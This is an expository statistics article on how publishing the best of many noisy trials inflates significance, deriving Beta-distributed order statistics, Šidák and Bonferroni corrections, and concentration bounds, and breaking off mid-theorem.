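# How selecting the best of many noisy results inflates reported significance

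## P-values, ranked results and a reporter who chooses what to show

Selective reporting, or cherry-picking, means running several noisy trials and publishing the ones that came out best. A trial here is anything that yields one noisy result, such as a run, a dataset, a subgroup of patients, a variant of a model or a single test. The p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, keeps its meaning only if the size of the results played no part in deciding which of them to publish. Otherwise, a weak or absent effect can look well established. The amount of inflation can be calculated with fairly elementary probability.

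Suppose a developer compares a new classification method with an old one on 30 datasets, and the new method has no true advantage. Noise still puts it ahead on about half of the datasets, and the developer publishes the ten with the largest gains. All ten numbers are accurate, and anyone who reruns the code will get them again, but a reader who applies a standard test to them will usually find a "significant" improvement. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (Komiyama and Maehara, 2018) models this situation mathematically, and its simulations include the case of ten results selected from thirty.

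*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates something similar with real data. The paper describes a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, and it includes a short fictional report, in which every figure is true, on a new way of measuring the distance between two series. The new measure deletes the first quarter of every series and then applies the standard measure. It beats the standard measure on all 20 datasets in the report, and on one of them it cuts the error rate from 14.8% to 8.0%. On the 85 datasets that the archive then held, it wins by at least one percentage point on 19 and loses or draws on 66, and on one dataset it lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points.

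Selective reporting can also distort comparisons of serious methods. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 benchmark datasets, then tested how high each method could rank if an author picked only four datasets to favor it. Four is a typical number for a paper in that field. With the right four datasets, 46% of the methods could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three.

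### The p-value and the one-sided z-test

Let $v_i$ be the result of trial $i$, which in the running case is the gain in accuracy on dataset $i$. Suppose that each result follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, the true effect, and variance 1. (If the standard deviation is known, dividing every result by it makes the variance 1.) The null hypothesis is that the true effect is zero, $\mu = 0$. The alternative here is $\mu > 0$, a real improvement of any size.

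The average $\bar v$ of $k$ independent results is again normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $1/k$. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{k}$ gives a number $z$ that follows the standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis holds. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed:

$$p = \bar\Phi(\sqrt{k}\,\bar v),$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. This is the one-sided z-test, "one-sided" because only gains count as extreme. If ten results average 0.6, then $z$ is about 1.90 and $p$ about 0.029.

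People call a p-value significant when it is at or below the significance level $\alpha$, most often 0.05. A single result has to reach 1.645 to be significant at the 0.05 level, but an average of ten has to reach only 0.52 because averaging shrinks the noise.

People easily confuse $p$ with $\alpha$. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the analyst fixes $\alpha$ before seeing the data and calculates $p$ from the data. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) trace the two to different origins in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of the evidence in a single experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule, and their $\alpha$ caps the share of true null hypotheses that the rule wrongly rejects in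 the long run.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this misreading, among others, in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

A p-value depends on the null hypothesis and on every other assumption used to calculate it. Greenland and colleagues include among these the assumption that nobody used the results to decide which analyses to present. A very small p-value is a sign that at least one of these assumptions, including the null hypothesis, is wrong. It may be small because the method works or because someone selected it for being small, and the p-value alone can't distinguish between the two.

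### Why p-values spread evenly when there is no effect

Under the null hypothesis a continuous p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let $Z$ be the test statistic, and pick any $u$ between 0 and 1. Because $\bar\Phi$ decreases steadily, $p$ is at most $u$ exactly when $Z$ is at least $\bar\Phi^{-1}(u)$, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $u$. So

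$$P(p \le u) = P\big(\bar\Phi(Z) \le u\big) = P\big(Z \ge \bar\Phi^{-1}(u)\big) = u,$$

which is the definition of a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. It is tempting to expect the p-values of a useless method to gather up near 1. They don't: one in twenty lands below 0.05, and one in twenty lands between 0.90 and 0.95.

The argument barely uses the normal distribution. *Proof* (Soch, 2022), an entry in an online collection of statistical proofs, gives the same short derivation for a general test statistic, with the test in the opposite direction. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) repeats the proof in an appendix and requires that the null hypothesis specify a single value and that the measured variable be continuous.

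If "no improvement" includes methods that are actually worse, the p-values for those methods are not evenly spread, but this is harmless because small p-values become rarer. At $\mu = -0.5$, a single trial gives a p-value of 0.05 or less only about 1.6% of the time. Discrete data have a similar effect. Suppose we toss a fair coin ten times and test whether it favours heads. The probability of nine or more heads is 0.011 and the probability of eight or more is 0.055, with no possible p-value in between. A test at the 0.05 level therefore raises a false alarm about 1.1% of the time rather than 5%.

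Statisticians allow for both cases by using a weaker requirement. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) defines a p-value as valid if, under the null hypothesis, it is uniform or "super-uniform", meaning that $P(p \le \alpha)$ is never more than $\alpha$. For discrete data, statisticians can also make the p-value exactly uniform again by counting only a random fraction of the probability of an exact tie, as *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) explains.

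A real effect pushes p-values towards zero. At $\mu = 1$, about 26% of single trials fall at or below 0.05.

Because p-values are uniformly distributed when a method has no effect, the same analysis applies whatever was measured. Thirty independent trials of a useless method give thirty independent draws from the same uniform distribution, whether they measure accuracy gains, survival times or exam scores. The trials must be independent because similar datasets give results that rise and fall together, and thirty such results are equivalent to fewer than thirty independent draws.

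### Ranked values and the Beta distribution

Give each trial its own p-value, $p_i = \bar\Phi(v_i)$, and sort them from smallest to largest:

$$p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(N)}.$$

The p-value at a given rank is an order statistic, so $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest and $p_{(3)}$ the third smallest. Larger gains have smaller p-values, so the developer who publishes the ten largest of 30 gains publishes the trials behind $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(10)}$.

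Each single p-value of a useless method is uniform, but a ranked one is not, since its place in the queue says something about its size. The family of distributions that describes it is the Beta distribution, which lives on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its density at $x$ is proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its variance is

$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}.$$

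With $a = b = 1$ the density is flat, so the family includes the uniform distribution. With $a = 1$ and a large $b$, nearly all the probability is concentrated near zero. When both parameters exceed 1, the density has a single hump, and raising them in proportion narrows the hump without changing the mean. For example, Beta(10, 21) and Beta(100, 210) both have a mean of about 0.32, but their standard deviations are about 0.083 and 0.027.

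Among $N$ independent p-values that are uniform under the null hypothesis, the $i$-th smallest has an exact Beta($i$, $N+1-i$) distribution. Komiyama and Maehara mistakenly write "$i$-th largest" when they state this result in their appendix. Their proof uses the $i$-th smallest, which must be right because the mean, $i/(N+1)$, increases with $i$.

### The reporter

There are $N$ trials, with independent results $v_1, \dots, v_N$, each normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The reporter sees all of them and chooses $k$ to publish. The reader sees only the published results and computes the z-test p-value from their average as if there were no others. (Komiyama and Maehara write $N_A$ for $N$ and $N_P$ for $k$.) With $N = 30$ and $k = 10$, the reporter can choose from just over 30 million selections.

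When the variance is known, the p-value depends on the published results only through their average, so the reporter can get the smallest p-value by publishing the $k$ largest results, without searching through other sets. Komiyama and Maehara point out that if the reader has to estimate the variance from the published results, a set with slightly lower values but less spread can sometimes give a smaller p-value than the top $k$.

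The model leaves out a good deal. Real results need not be normal (the usual defence is that sums of many small influences are roughly normal), and real datasets are seldom independent. Also, $\mu$ is the average gain over the whole population of datasets that the claim is about, so $\mu = 0$ is compatible with a method that helps on some datasets and hurts on others. Dropping the first quarter of a series may well help with a few kinds of data, but the claim that it helps in general is false.

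The model does not require bad faith either. A developer who looks at the 20 weaker results and sincerely concludes that those datasets were unsuitable will publish the same ten numbers as one who hides the weaker results deliberately. Significance is inflated because the choice depends on the results. If the developer picks ten datasets before running anything, the average of their results is still normal with variance $1/10$ and the p-value is still uniform under the null hypothesis, however many other datasets exist. Roque and colleagues use "cherry-picking" more broadly than the selection described here, for any deliberate or random choice of a few datasets that may not be representative.

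Dau and colleagues praise a paper that tested its algorithm on 17 of the archive's datasets and explained that the algorithm was slow and those datasets were small. They also quote papers that used 22 or 48 datasets without giving a reason, but concede that they can't tell whether the datasets were cherry-picked. For some years they gave the archive only to people who informally pledged to test on all of it, but some users still tested on only part of it.

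A reporter can still choose which results to show. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) covers 28 studies of methods for choosing which variables to feed into a model, and each study uses between 2 and 19 datasets. The paper observes that a researcher with enough computing power could run many more datasets and keep the ones where the new method wins. This range doesn't show that anyone did so, but it does mean that a short list of datasets would not look odd.

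### Many hypotheses, many trials of one hypothesis, and choosing for use

Three different activities go under the name of picking the best result, and criticism of one often lands on another.

A study can test many hypotheses and report all of them. Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, gives the example of a study that looked for links between more than 100 foods and prostate cancer. Its abstract named three foods with significant associations: tomatoes, tomato sauce and pizza. Each food is a separate question, so pizza could be linked to prostate cancer even if cabbage is not. Someone who reads the whole paper can count the foods and adjust for the number. Benjamini thinks that leaving out the adjustment does as much harm as hidden selection but is easy to correct, and he sees nothing wrong with highlighting results in itself.

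The reporter tests one hypothesis on many trials and reports some of them. There is a single $\mu$, and the 20 unpublished datasets bear on it as directly as the ten published ones. Komiyama and Maehara distinguish their problem from multiple testing in the same way. If every null hypothesis is true, the arithmetic of the smallest p-value is the same for both problems, because each involves thirty uniform draws. But the food study's reader lacks an adjustment, while the reporter's reader lacks data on the very question at issue and normally doesn't know $N$. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) say that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed, which covers both problems.

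Choosing an option to use is different from reporting a result. A hospital with five models for predicting a disease has to use one of them or none. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that whoever must decide should take the option with the highest expected utility, regardless of p-values. If the hospital tested all five equally well and knows nothing else about them, that option is the top scorer, even when its lead is far from significant. The winning score is a problem only if the hospital then presents it as the accuracy patients can expect, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how accurate the model is.

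Which of these activities a set of results falls under can depend on how the claim is worded. Suppose a drug trial splits its patients into 20 subgroups, and the drug does well among women over 60. The claim "the drug works in women over 60" is one of 20 hypotheses, and the reader needs to know about the other 19. If the claim is instead "the drug works", and those women are the only evidence shown, then there is a single hypothesis and 19 other tests of it have gone unreported.

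## How small the best of many p-values gets by chance

Suppose the developer with 30 datasets publishes only the result with the largest gain, and therefore the smallest p-value, instead of ten results. The new method still has no true advantage. A reader who assumes only one test was run expects a false alarm 5% of the time at the 0.05 level, but the actual rate is 79%.

The calculation is easiest from the other side. The smallest p-value is above $x$ only if all $N$ of them are. Under the null hypothesis each one is above $x$ with probability $1-x$, and because the trials are independent, these probabilities multiply:

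$$P(p_{(1)} > x) = (1-x)^N, \quad\text{so}\quad P(p_{(1)} \le x) = 1-(1-x)^N.$$

Differentiating $1-(1-x)^N$ gives $N(1-x)^{N-1}$, the density of the Beta(1, $N$) distribution. Setting $x = \alpha$ in $1-(1-x)^N$ gives the chance that at least one of $N$ useless trials is significant. Komiyama and Maehara state this as their first theorem.

One in 20 null p-values falls below 0.05, so it is natural to guess that a reporter needs about 20 trials to have an even chance of a significant one. In fact 14 are enough (51%). Twenty trials do produce one significant result on average, but that average includes runs of luck with two or three, and 36% of the time there are none. For small $\alpha$, $(1-\alpha)^N$ is close to $e^{-\alpha N}$, so the chance passes one half when $N$ is about $0.69/\alpha$. Lowering the level to 0.005 raises the number from 14 to 139, which is a real obstacle for someone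 running clinical trials and not much of one for someone running scripts. (Komiyama and Maehara give the number of trials needed as of order $\log(1/(1-\alpha))$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that is about a twentieth of a trial, and they must mean the reciprocal, about 19.5.)

The smallest of $N$ null p-values, $p_{(1)}$, has a mean of $1/(N+1)$. If we add one more null trial, its p-value is uniform, so the probability that it falls below $p_{(1)}$ equals the mean of $p_{(1)}$. The new p-value falls below $p_{(1)}$ exactly when it is the smallest of all $N+1$, and each is equally likely to be the smallest, so this probability is $1/(N+1)$. Likewise, the new p-value falls below $p_{(k)}$ exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $N+1$, so $p_{(k)}$ has a mean of $k/(N+1)$.

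| Trials $N$ | Chance that the smallest p-value is 0.05 or less | Mean of the smallest | Median of the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.167 | 0.129 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.067 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 30 | 79% | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Putanumonit's blog post *P-Vices* uses these means as a rough check. If four tests give p-values near 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then together they look like four tests of effects that don't exist. The post also examines a gambling tip. The Philadelphia Eagles, an American football team, had beaten the bookmakers' handicap in all ten games that they played on turf, as underdogs, after gaining more than 150 yards by rushing in their previous game. If each game is a coin toss, the p-value is 1/1024. But the post estimates that a tipster could describe a game in more than 4,000 such ways. Among 4,000 independent records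 of ten coin tosses, the chance of at least one perfect record is about 98%. This figure is rough because real descriptions share games and so are not independent. The tip failed, as the Eagles were six-point underdogs and lost by 11.

If the p-values are valid but not exactly uniform, $1-(1-\alpha)^N$ is an upper limit on the chance that the smallest is at most $\alpha$. For 20 tests at $\alpha = 0.05$, that limit is 64%, but the best of 20 ten-toss coin tests is significant only about 19% of the time, because each test has a false alarm rate of 1.1%.

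### Šidák and Bonferroni

Anyone who knows $N$ can run the formula backwards. The aim is a stricter level $\alpha'$ for the individual p-values, such that the smallest of them reaches it with probability exactly $\alpha$. Solving $1-(1-\alpha')^N = \alpha$ gives

$$\alpha' = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N},$$

which is the Šidák correction. For 20 trials and $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 0.00256. Equivalently, one can leave $\alpha$ alone and replace the smallest p-value $p$ by $1-(1-p)^N$, which is uniform under the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.01 that was the best of 20 becomes 0.18, while 0.001 becomes 0.020 and stays significant.

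The formula predates its usual name. *Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (Brilhante, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) credits the cut-off to Tippett, who in 1931 used the smallest p-value from several studies to test whether all their null hypotheses were true. In physics, *On goodness-of-fit tests for arbitrary multivariate models* (Shtembari and Caldwell, 2022) uses the formula to look for signs of an unknown signal in data with $n$ independent dimensions. It computes one p-value per dimension against the known background, takes the smallest, $p$, and converts it with the Beta(1, $n$) distribution function, $1-(1-p)^n$.

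Šidák's formula relies on independence, because it multiplies probabilities. The Bonferroni correction adds them instead. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$P(p_{(1)} \le x) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(p_i \le x) = Nx.$$

Testing each p-value at $\alpha/N$ therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below $\alpha$. Each term in the sum involves only one p-value, so dependence between the trials doesn't matter. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this method a classic among those valid under any dependence.

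This generality makes the Bonferroni correction only slightly stricter than Šidák's when the trials are independent. For 20 trials, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0025 and Šidák's is 0.00256. At $\alpha = 0.05$, Šidák's is never more than 2.6% larger for any number of trials. Putanumonit points out that $1-(1-\alpha/N)^N \approx 1-e^{-\alpha} \approx \alpha$, so the Bonferroni limit is also a good estimate. The two corrections differ substantially only for p-values that are not significant after either correction. For example, a best-of-20 p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.46 with Šidák and 0.60 with Bonferroni.

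The Bonferroni limit is sometimes exact. Suppose an analyst runs a single trial, tests for an improvement and for a deterioration, and reports whichever looks better. The two p-values are $p$ and $1-p$. They can't both be at or below 0.025, so the chances of each add up, and the smaller one is at or below 0.025 exactly 5% of the time. Šidák's cut-off for two trials is 0.0253, which gives a false alarm rate of 5.06% here. The excess is trivial, but it means that Šidák's formula is not valid under every form of dependence. At the opposite extreme, if all 20 trials are copies of one trial, there is only one p-value, and dividing $\alpha$ by 20 makes the test twenty times too strict.

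### Several significant results at once

A cautious reader might ask for three significant results instead of one. If the three published trials were the only ones run, three null p-values would all fall below 0.05 once in 8,000 attempts. If the three were chosen from 20 null trials, at least three p-values would fall below 0.05 about once in 13 attempts.

The calculation uses a simple identity. The $k$-th smallest p-value is at or below $x$ exactly when at least $k$ of the $N$ p-values are. Each of them is at or below $x$ with probability $x$, independently of the rest, so the number that are follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. Therefore

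$$P(p_{(k)} \le x) = \sum_{j=k}^{N} \binom{N}{j} x^j (1-x)^{N-j}.$$

To recover the Beta distribution, differentiate the sum. The derivative of each term has a positive part and a negative part, and the negative part of the term for $j$ cancels the positive part of the term for $j+1$. Only the positive part of the term for $k$ is left:

$$N\binom{N-1}{k-1}x^{k-1}(1-x)^{N-k}.$$

This is the density of Beta($k$, $N+1-k$). It describes one of the $N$ p-values falling at $x$, with $k-1$ of the others below it and the remaining $N-k$ above.

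Wilkinson published a test in 1951 whose original purpose, according to *Combine p-values using Wilkinson's method*, a help page for the statistical language R, was to find the probability of getting at least a given number of significant results by chance in a group of tests. With 20 trials at the 0.05 level, that probability is 64% for at least one, 26% for at least two, 7.5% for at least three and 1.6% for at least four. Requiring more significant results therefore makes it harder to meet the requirement by chance if the number of trials is fixed, but whoever reports the results can offset this by running more trials. An even chance of at least three significant results takes 54 trials, compared with 14 for at least one.

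Testing only the smallest p-value can lead to a very different conclusion from methods that also use the others, because it ignores how small the others are. Brilhante and colleagues analyse 19 studies of lung cancer in women exposed to other people's tobacco smoke. The smallest p-value is 0.0027, which Šidák's formula for 19 trials adjusts to 0.0501. This just misses significance, by so little that the rounding of 0.0027 could change the result. Every other method they try rejects the hypothesis that there is no effect in any study. Four of the 19 p-values are below 0.05, whereas chance would produce one on average, and four or more only 1.3% of the time. Brilhante and colleagues nonetheless consider four so few that the smallest p-value should be expected to fail. The fourth smallest p-value is 0.0143, and the probability that at least four of 19 null p-values are that small is about 0.00014.

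Reporting 0.00014 is valid, however, only if the analyst chose the fourth smallest p-value before seeing the data. Someone who tries every rank and reports the most impressive result is picking the best of 19 tests. Vovk and Wang (2019) describe rules for both cases. Rüger's rule extends Bonferroni to any rank fixed in advance by multiplying the $k$-th smallest p-value by $N/k$. It works because the expected number of p-values at or below $x$ is $Nx$, whatever the dependence between them, and a count with mean $Nx$ reaches $k$ with probability at most $Nx/k$. Hommel's rule takes the smallest of these products over all ranks and multiplies it by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ to correct for choosing among ranks. Simes showed that this factor is unnecessary for independent p-values.

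For the tobacco studies, the smallest product is the one for the first rank, so Simes's rule gives a combined p-value of 0.051. Hommel's factor of about 3.5 raises it to 0.18. Rules that don't assume independence have to allow for very unlikely arrangements of the p-values, so their limits can be much higher. Rüger's limit on the chance that at least three of 20 p-values fall below 0.05 is one third, more than four times the 7.5% chance for independent trials.

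### The better of two attempts

Selection can involve as few as two trials. For example, a researcher might run an experiment, get a p-value above 0.05, repeat the experiment, and report the smaller of the two p-values. Brilhante and colleagues call the reported value a "fake" p-value. They consider repeating the experiment desirable and object only to keeping the better result and dropping the other.

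The smaller of two independent null p-values follows Beta(1, 2). Its density, $2(1-x)$, falls linearly from 2 to 0, and its mean is one third. It is at or below 0.05 with probability $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, so a single repeat nearly doubles the rate of false alarms. The best of $\ell$ attempts follows Beta(1, $\ell$). The transformation $1-(1-p)^\ell$ would make it uniform again, but nobody outside the laboratory knows $\ell$. Brilhante and colleagues think two attempts is the most likely number, because repeating an experiment takes time and most people give up after two failures. That may be right for laboratory work, but it is less convincing when a developer can start another run in a minute.

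Strictly, Beta(1, 2) describes someone who always runs the experiment twice. A researcher who stops after a significant first result has the same 9.75% chance of getting a significant result, and below 0.05 the distribution differs only slightly (the chance of reporting 0.01 or less is 1.95% instead of 1.99%). A bigger difficulty is that Brilhante and colleagues expect the researcher to report nothing after two failures. Every published p-value would then be below 0.05, so Beta(1, 2), which puts most of its probability well above 0.05, can't be the distribution of published p-values. If the researcher publishes the first p-value at or below 0.05 and otherwise publishes nothing, the published p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, however many attempts there were.

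One of their own examples, a set of 25 p-values from a published assessment of meta-analysis, looks much more like this. The largest is 0.069. If these were ordinary null p-values, the largest would follow Beta(25, 1), with a mean of 25/26. Brilhante and colleagues suppose instead that the p-values are uniform up to some unknown ceiling, which they estimate as 0.069 × 26/25, or 0.0718. When they divide all 25 by 0.0718, the results look like ordinary uniform draws. A strong real effect would have crowded the p-values towards zero, so this pattern is roughly what we would expect from trials with no real effect and a filter that lets through only p-values below about 0.07. With just 25 values, though, it is hard to rule out a weak effect.

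Santos, Brilhante and Mendonça (2024), in *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values*, consider $n$ p-values, of which $n_f$ are fake, meaning that each is the smaller of two. A genuine p-value exceeds $x$ with probability $1-x$, and a fake one with probability $(1-x)^2$. The smallest of the $n$ exceeds $x$ only if they all do, which has probability $(1-x)^{n+n_f}$, so it follows a Beta(1, $n+n_f$) distribution. Each fake p-value counts as two trials, so the formula should use the number of trials run rather than the number of p-values reported.

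Fake p-values also distort other methods of combining p-values, and the resulting distributions have no convenient formula. Santos and colleagues simulated these distributions for 3 to 26 p-values, with up to a third of them fake. One of the methods, Fisher's, rejects the null hypothesis if the sum of $-2\ln p$ over all the p-values is large. For ten genuine p-values, the cut-off at the 0.05 level is 31.4. If three of the ten are fake, the cut-off should be 34.7, and an analyst who still uses 31.4 gets a false alarm slightly more than 10% of the time.

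### How far a ranked p-value strays from its mean

For any particular $N$ and $k$, a computer can evaluate the exact Beta distribution. A proof that covers every $N$ and $k$ requires a formula that is easy to handle, even if it is only approximate. A concentration bound provides such a formula by giving an upper limit on the probability that a random quantity differs from its mean by more than a given amount.

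The bound that Komiyama and Maehara use for their theorem about publishing the top $k$ results comes from Marchal and Arbel (2017), in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*. A random variable $X$ with mean $m$ is sub-Gaussian with variance factor $\sigma^2$ if

$$E\big[e^{\lambda(X-m)}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} \quad\text{for every real } \lambda.$$

For a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$ the two sides are equal, so the condition roughly means that the tails of $X$ are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. To get a probability out of it, take any positive $\lambda$. Then $X-m$ exceeds $t$ exactly when $e^{\lambda(X-m)}$ exceeds $e^{\lambda t}$, and a positive quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

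$$P(X-m > t) \le e^{-\lambda t + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2},$$

and choosing $\lambda = t/\sigma^2$, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives $e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$.

By a classic result of Hoeffding, anything confined to the interval from 0 to 1 has a variance factor of at most 1/4. That alone would be useless here, since the resulting bound doesn't improve as the number of trials grows. Marchal and Arbel prove that for Beta($a$, $b$) the factor is at most

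$$\frac{1}{4(a+b+1)}.$$

*Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis Guarantees from Subgaussianity* (2016) had already proved this with a 2 in place of the 4. When $a = b$, Marchal and Arbel's expression equals the variance of the distribution, which is the smallest possible variance factor. They prove this case by comparing two power series term by term. When $a \neq b$, they need a differential equation, and the best possible factor lies strictly between the variance and their expression.

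A ranked null p-value has $a + b = N+1$, so

$$P\Big(p_{(k)} > \frac{k}{N+1} + t\Big) \le e^{-2(N+2)t^2}.$$

The same limit applies to the chance of falling more than $t$ below the mean. (Komiyama and Maehara drop a minus sign when they write down this lower half.)

The bound is moderately loose for the tenth smallest of 30 p-values, which has a mean of 0.323. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = 0.216$, so $p_{(10)}$ is below 0.54 with probability at least 95%. The exact 95% point of Beta(10, 21) is 0.465. The bound is much looser for the smallest of 100 p-values, where it gives 0.13 and the exact value is 0.030. The probability that the smallest of 100 null p-values exceeds 0.13 is less than one in a million, but the bound only limits it to 5%.

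Part of the loss would occur even with a normal variable. The exact 95% point of a normal distribution is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, while $e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ doesn't fall to 0.05 until 2.45 standard deviations. This difference accounts for most of the gap in the case of ten out of 30.

The much larger gap for the smallest p-value has a different cause, which is that $k$ doesn't appear in $e^{-2(N+2)t^2}$ at all. The bound allows the same deviation $t$ for every rank. But if $m = k/(N+1)$ is the mean, the variance of $p_{(k)}$ is

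$$\frac{m(1-m)}{N+2},$$

and the variance factor simply replaces $m(1-m)$ with 1/4, the largest value it can take. For ten out of 30, $m(1-m)$ is 0.22, so little changes. For the smallest of 100 it is 0.0098, about 25 times less than 1/4, and the bound therefore works with a standard deviation five times too large.

The bound on the smallest p-value gets looser as the number of trials grows, because the smallest p-value shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ but the deviation that the bound allows shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 trials, the exact 95% point is 0.0003 and the bound gives 0.012, about 40 times as much. When $k$ is a fixed share of $N$, the mean of the $k$th smallest p-value stays the same as $N$ grows, and the bound approaches it. For the hundredth smallest of 300 p-values, the bound gives 0.40 and the exact value is 0.38, so the bound is reasonable for studying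 large groups of published results.

The lower-side bound is too loose to be useful for the smallest p-value. The exact probability that the best of 100 useless trials has a p-value of 0.005 or less is 39%. The mean of the smallest p-value is only 0.0099, so $t$, the distance below the mean, is 0.0049, and the bound is 99.5%. Even for a p-value below zero, which is impossible, the bound is 98%.

### Bounds that work near zero

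A difference of 0.02 between two p-values near zero may be enormous or negligible, depending on their sizes. Comparing them by their ratio makes more sense, and the better bounds do this in some form.

Henzi and Dümbgen (2022), in *Various New Inequalities for Beta Distributions*, start from an older bound of the Chernoff type, which uses relative entropy, a measure of how much two probabilities differ:

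$$P(X > x) \le e^{-(a+b)K(m,x)}, \qquad K(m,x) = m\ln\frac{m}{x} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-x},$$

for $x$ above the mean $m$. Because $K$ contains the ratio of $m$ to $x$, it takes account of how close both are to zero. For the smallest of 100 p-values this lowers the 95% limit from 0.13 to 0.056. They then improve the bound. For $b \ge a > 1$ and $x \ge m$, their version is

$$P(X > x) \le \frac12\left(\frac{x}{m}\right)^{b(a-1)/(b+1)}\left(\frac{1-x}{1-m}\right)^{b}.$$

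The older bound raises the ratio $x/m$ to the power $a$, and since this ratio is greater than 1, a smaller exponent makes the bound tighter. A Beta distribution with $b \ge a$ has its longer tail on the right, so its mean is at or above its median. At most half of the probability then lies above the mean, which allows the factor of one half in the bound. For $a = 1$, Henzi and Dümbgen's bound is $(1-x)^b$, which is the exact probability that the smallest p-value exceeds $x$.

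Skorski (2021), in *Bernstein-Type Bounds for Beta Distribution*, puts the true variance $v$ into the exponent. For $b \ge a$,

$$P(X > m + t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2(v + ct/3)}\right), \qquad c = \frac{2(b-a)}{(a+b)(a+b+2)}.$$

For small $t$ this is the bound for a normal variable with the correct variance. For larger $t$ the term with $c$ dominates, and the bound falls off like $e^{-t}$ rather than $e^{-t^2}$. The slower decay is necessary because a skewed Beta distribution has a longer right tail than a normal one. Skorski notes that even the best possible sub-Gaussian bound is much worse than this one for skewed distributions.

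The following are the values that each method guarantees the ranked p-value will stay below with 95% probability.

| Method | Tenth smallest of 30 | Smallest of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Beta distribution | 0.465 | 0.030 |
| Sub-Gaussian | 0.539 | 0.131 |
| Relative entropy, older form | 0.541 | 0.056 |
| Bernstein type | 0.547 | 0.060 |
| Relative entropy, improved form | 0.487 | 0.030 |

The older relative-entropy bound and the Bernstein-type bound gain nothing for the tenth smallest of 30, where they are marginally worse than the plain sub-Gaussian one. Their advantage is confined to means near 0 or 1. *On the Non-asymptotic and Sharp Lower Tail Bounds of Random Variables* (2018) warns that the sub-Gaussian bound may not be sharp when one parameter is much smaller than the other, and gives a bound with the right form for that case. If $b > a$, the probability of exceeding the mean by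 $t$ is at most

$$2\exp\big(-C\min(b^2t^2/a,\; bt)\big).$$

For the smallest p-value, $a = 1$ and $b = N$, so the formula depends on $N$ and $t$ only through $Nt$, as expected, since the smallest p-value shrinks like $1/N$. The formula describes how the tail behaves, but we can't use it to calculate a number for the table because the constant $C$ is unspecified.

For the lower side, where the suspicious reader's question lies, adding up probabilities works well. The $k$-th smallest p-value is at or below $x$ only if some group of $k$ trials all have p-values at or below $x$. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ such groups, and for independent trials each one succeeds with probability $x^k$, so

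$$P(p_{(k)} \le x) \le \binom{N}{k}x^k.$$

With $k = 1$, this formula is the Bonferroni limit again. For the chance that the best of 100 trials reaches 0.005, it gives 50%, while the exact figure is 39% and the sub-Gaussian bound is 99.5%. For three results below 0.05 among 20, it gives 14%, while the exact figure is 7.5%. It gets more accurate as $x$ gets smaller. For the four smallest p-values in the tobacco studies, it gives 0.00016, while the exact figure is 0.00014.

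## Publishing the top group of results instead of the single best

Komiyama and Maehara conclude that demanding more than one result, an obvious remedy for best-of-N reporting, can make false claims easier. Suppose the developer with the useless method always publishes the results from the best third of the datasets. The method looks significant 14% of the time with one result out of three, about 54% with three out of nine, and about 99% with ten out of 30.

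These figures are for the reader's z-test on the average of the published results, so the individual results don't have to be significant. The largest of three null results averages 0.85, well below the 1.645 required for a single result to be significant. The ten largest of 30 average 1.06, about twice the 0.52 required for an average of ten.

### The theorem and its proof

Komiyama and Maehara's second theorem covers groups of any size. Let the true effect be zero, and choose a significance level $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, both between 0 and 1, and a margin $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. If

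$$\frac{k}{N} \le \frac12 - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad k \ge \max\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{8\ln(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

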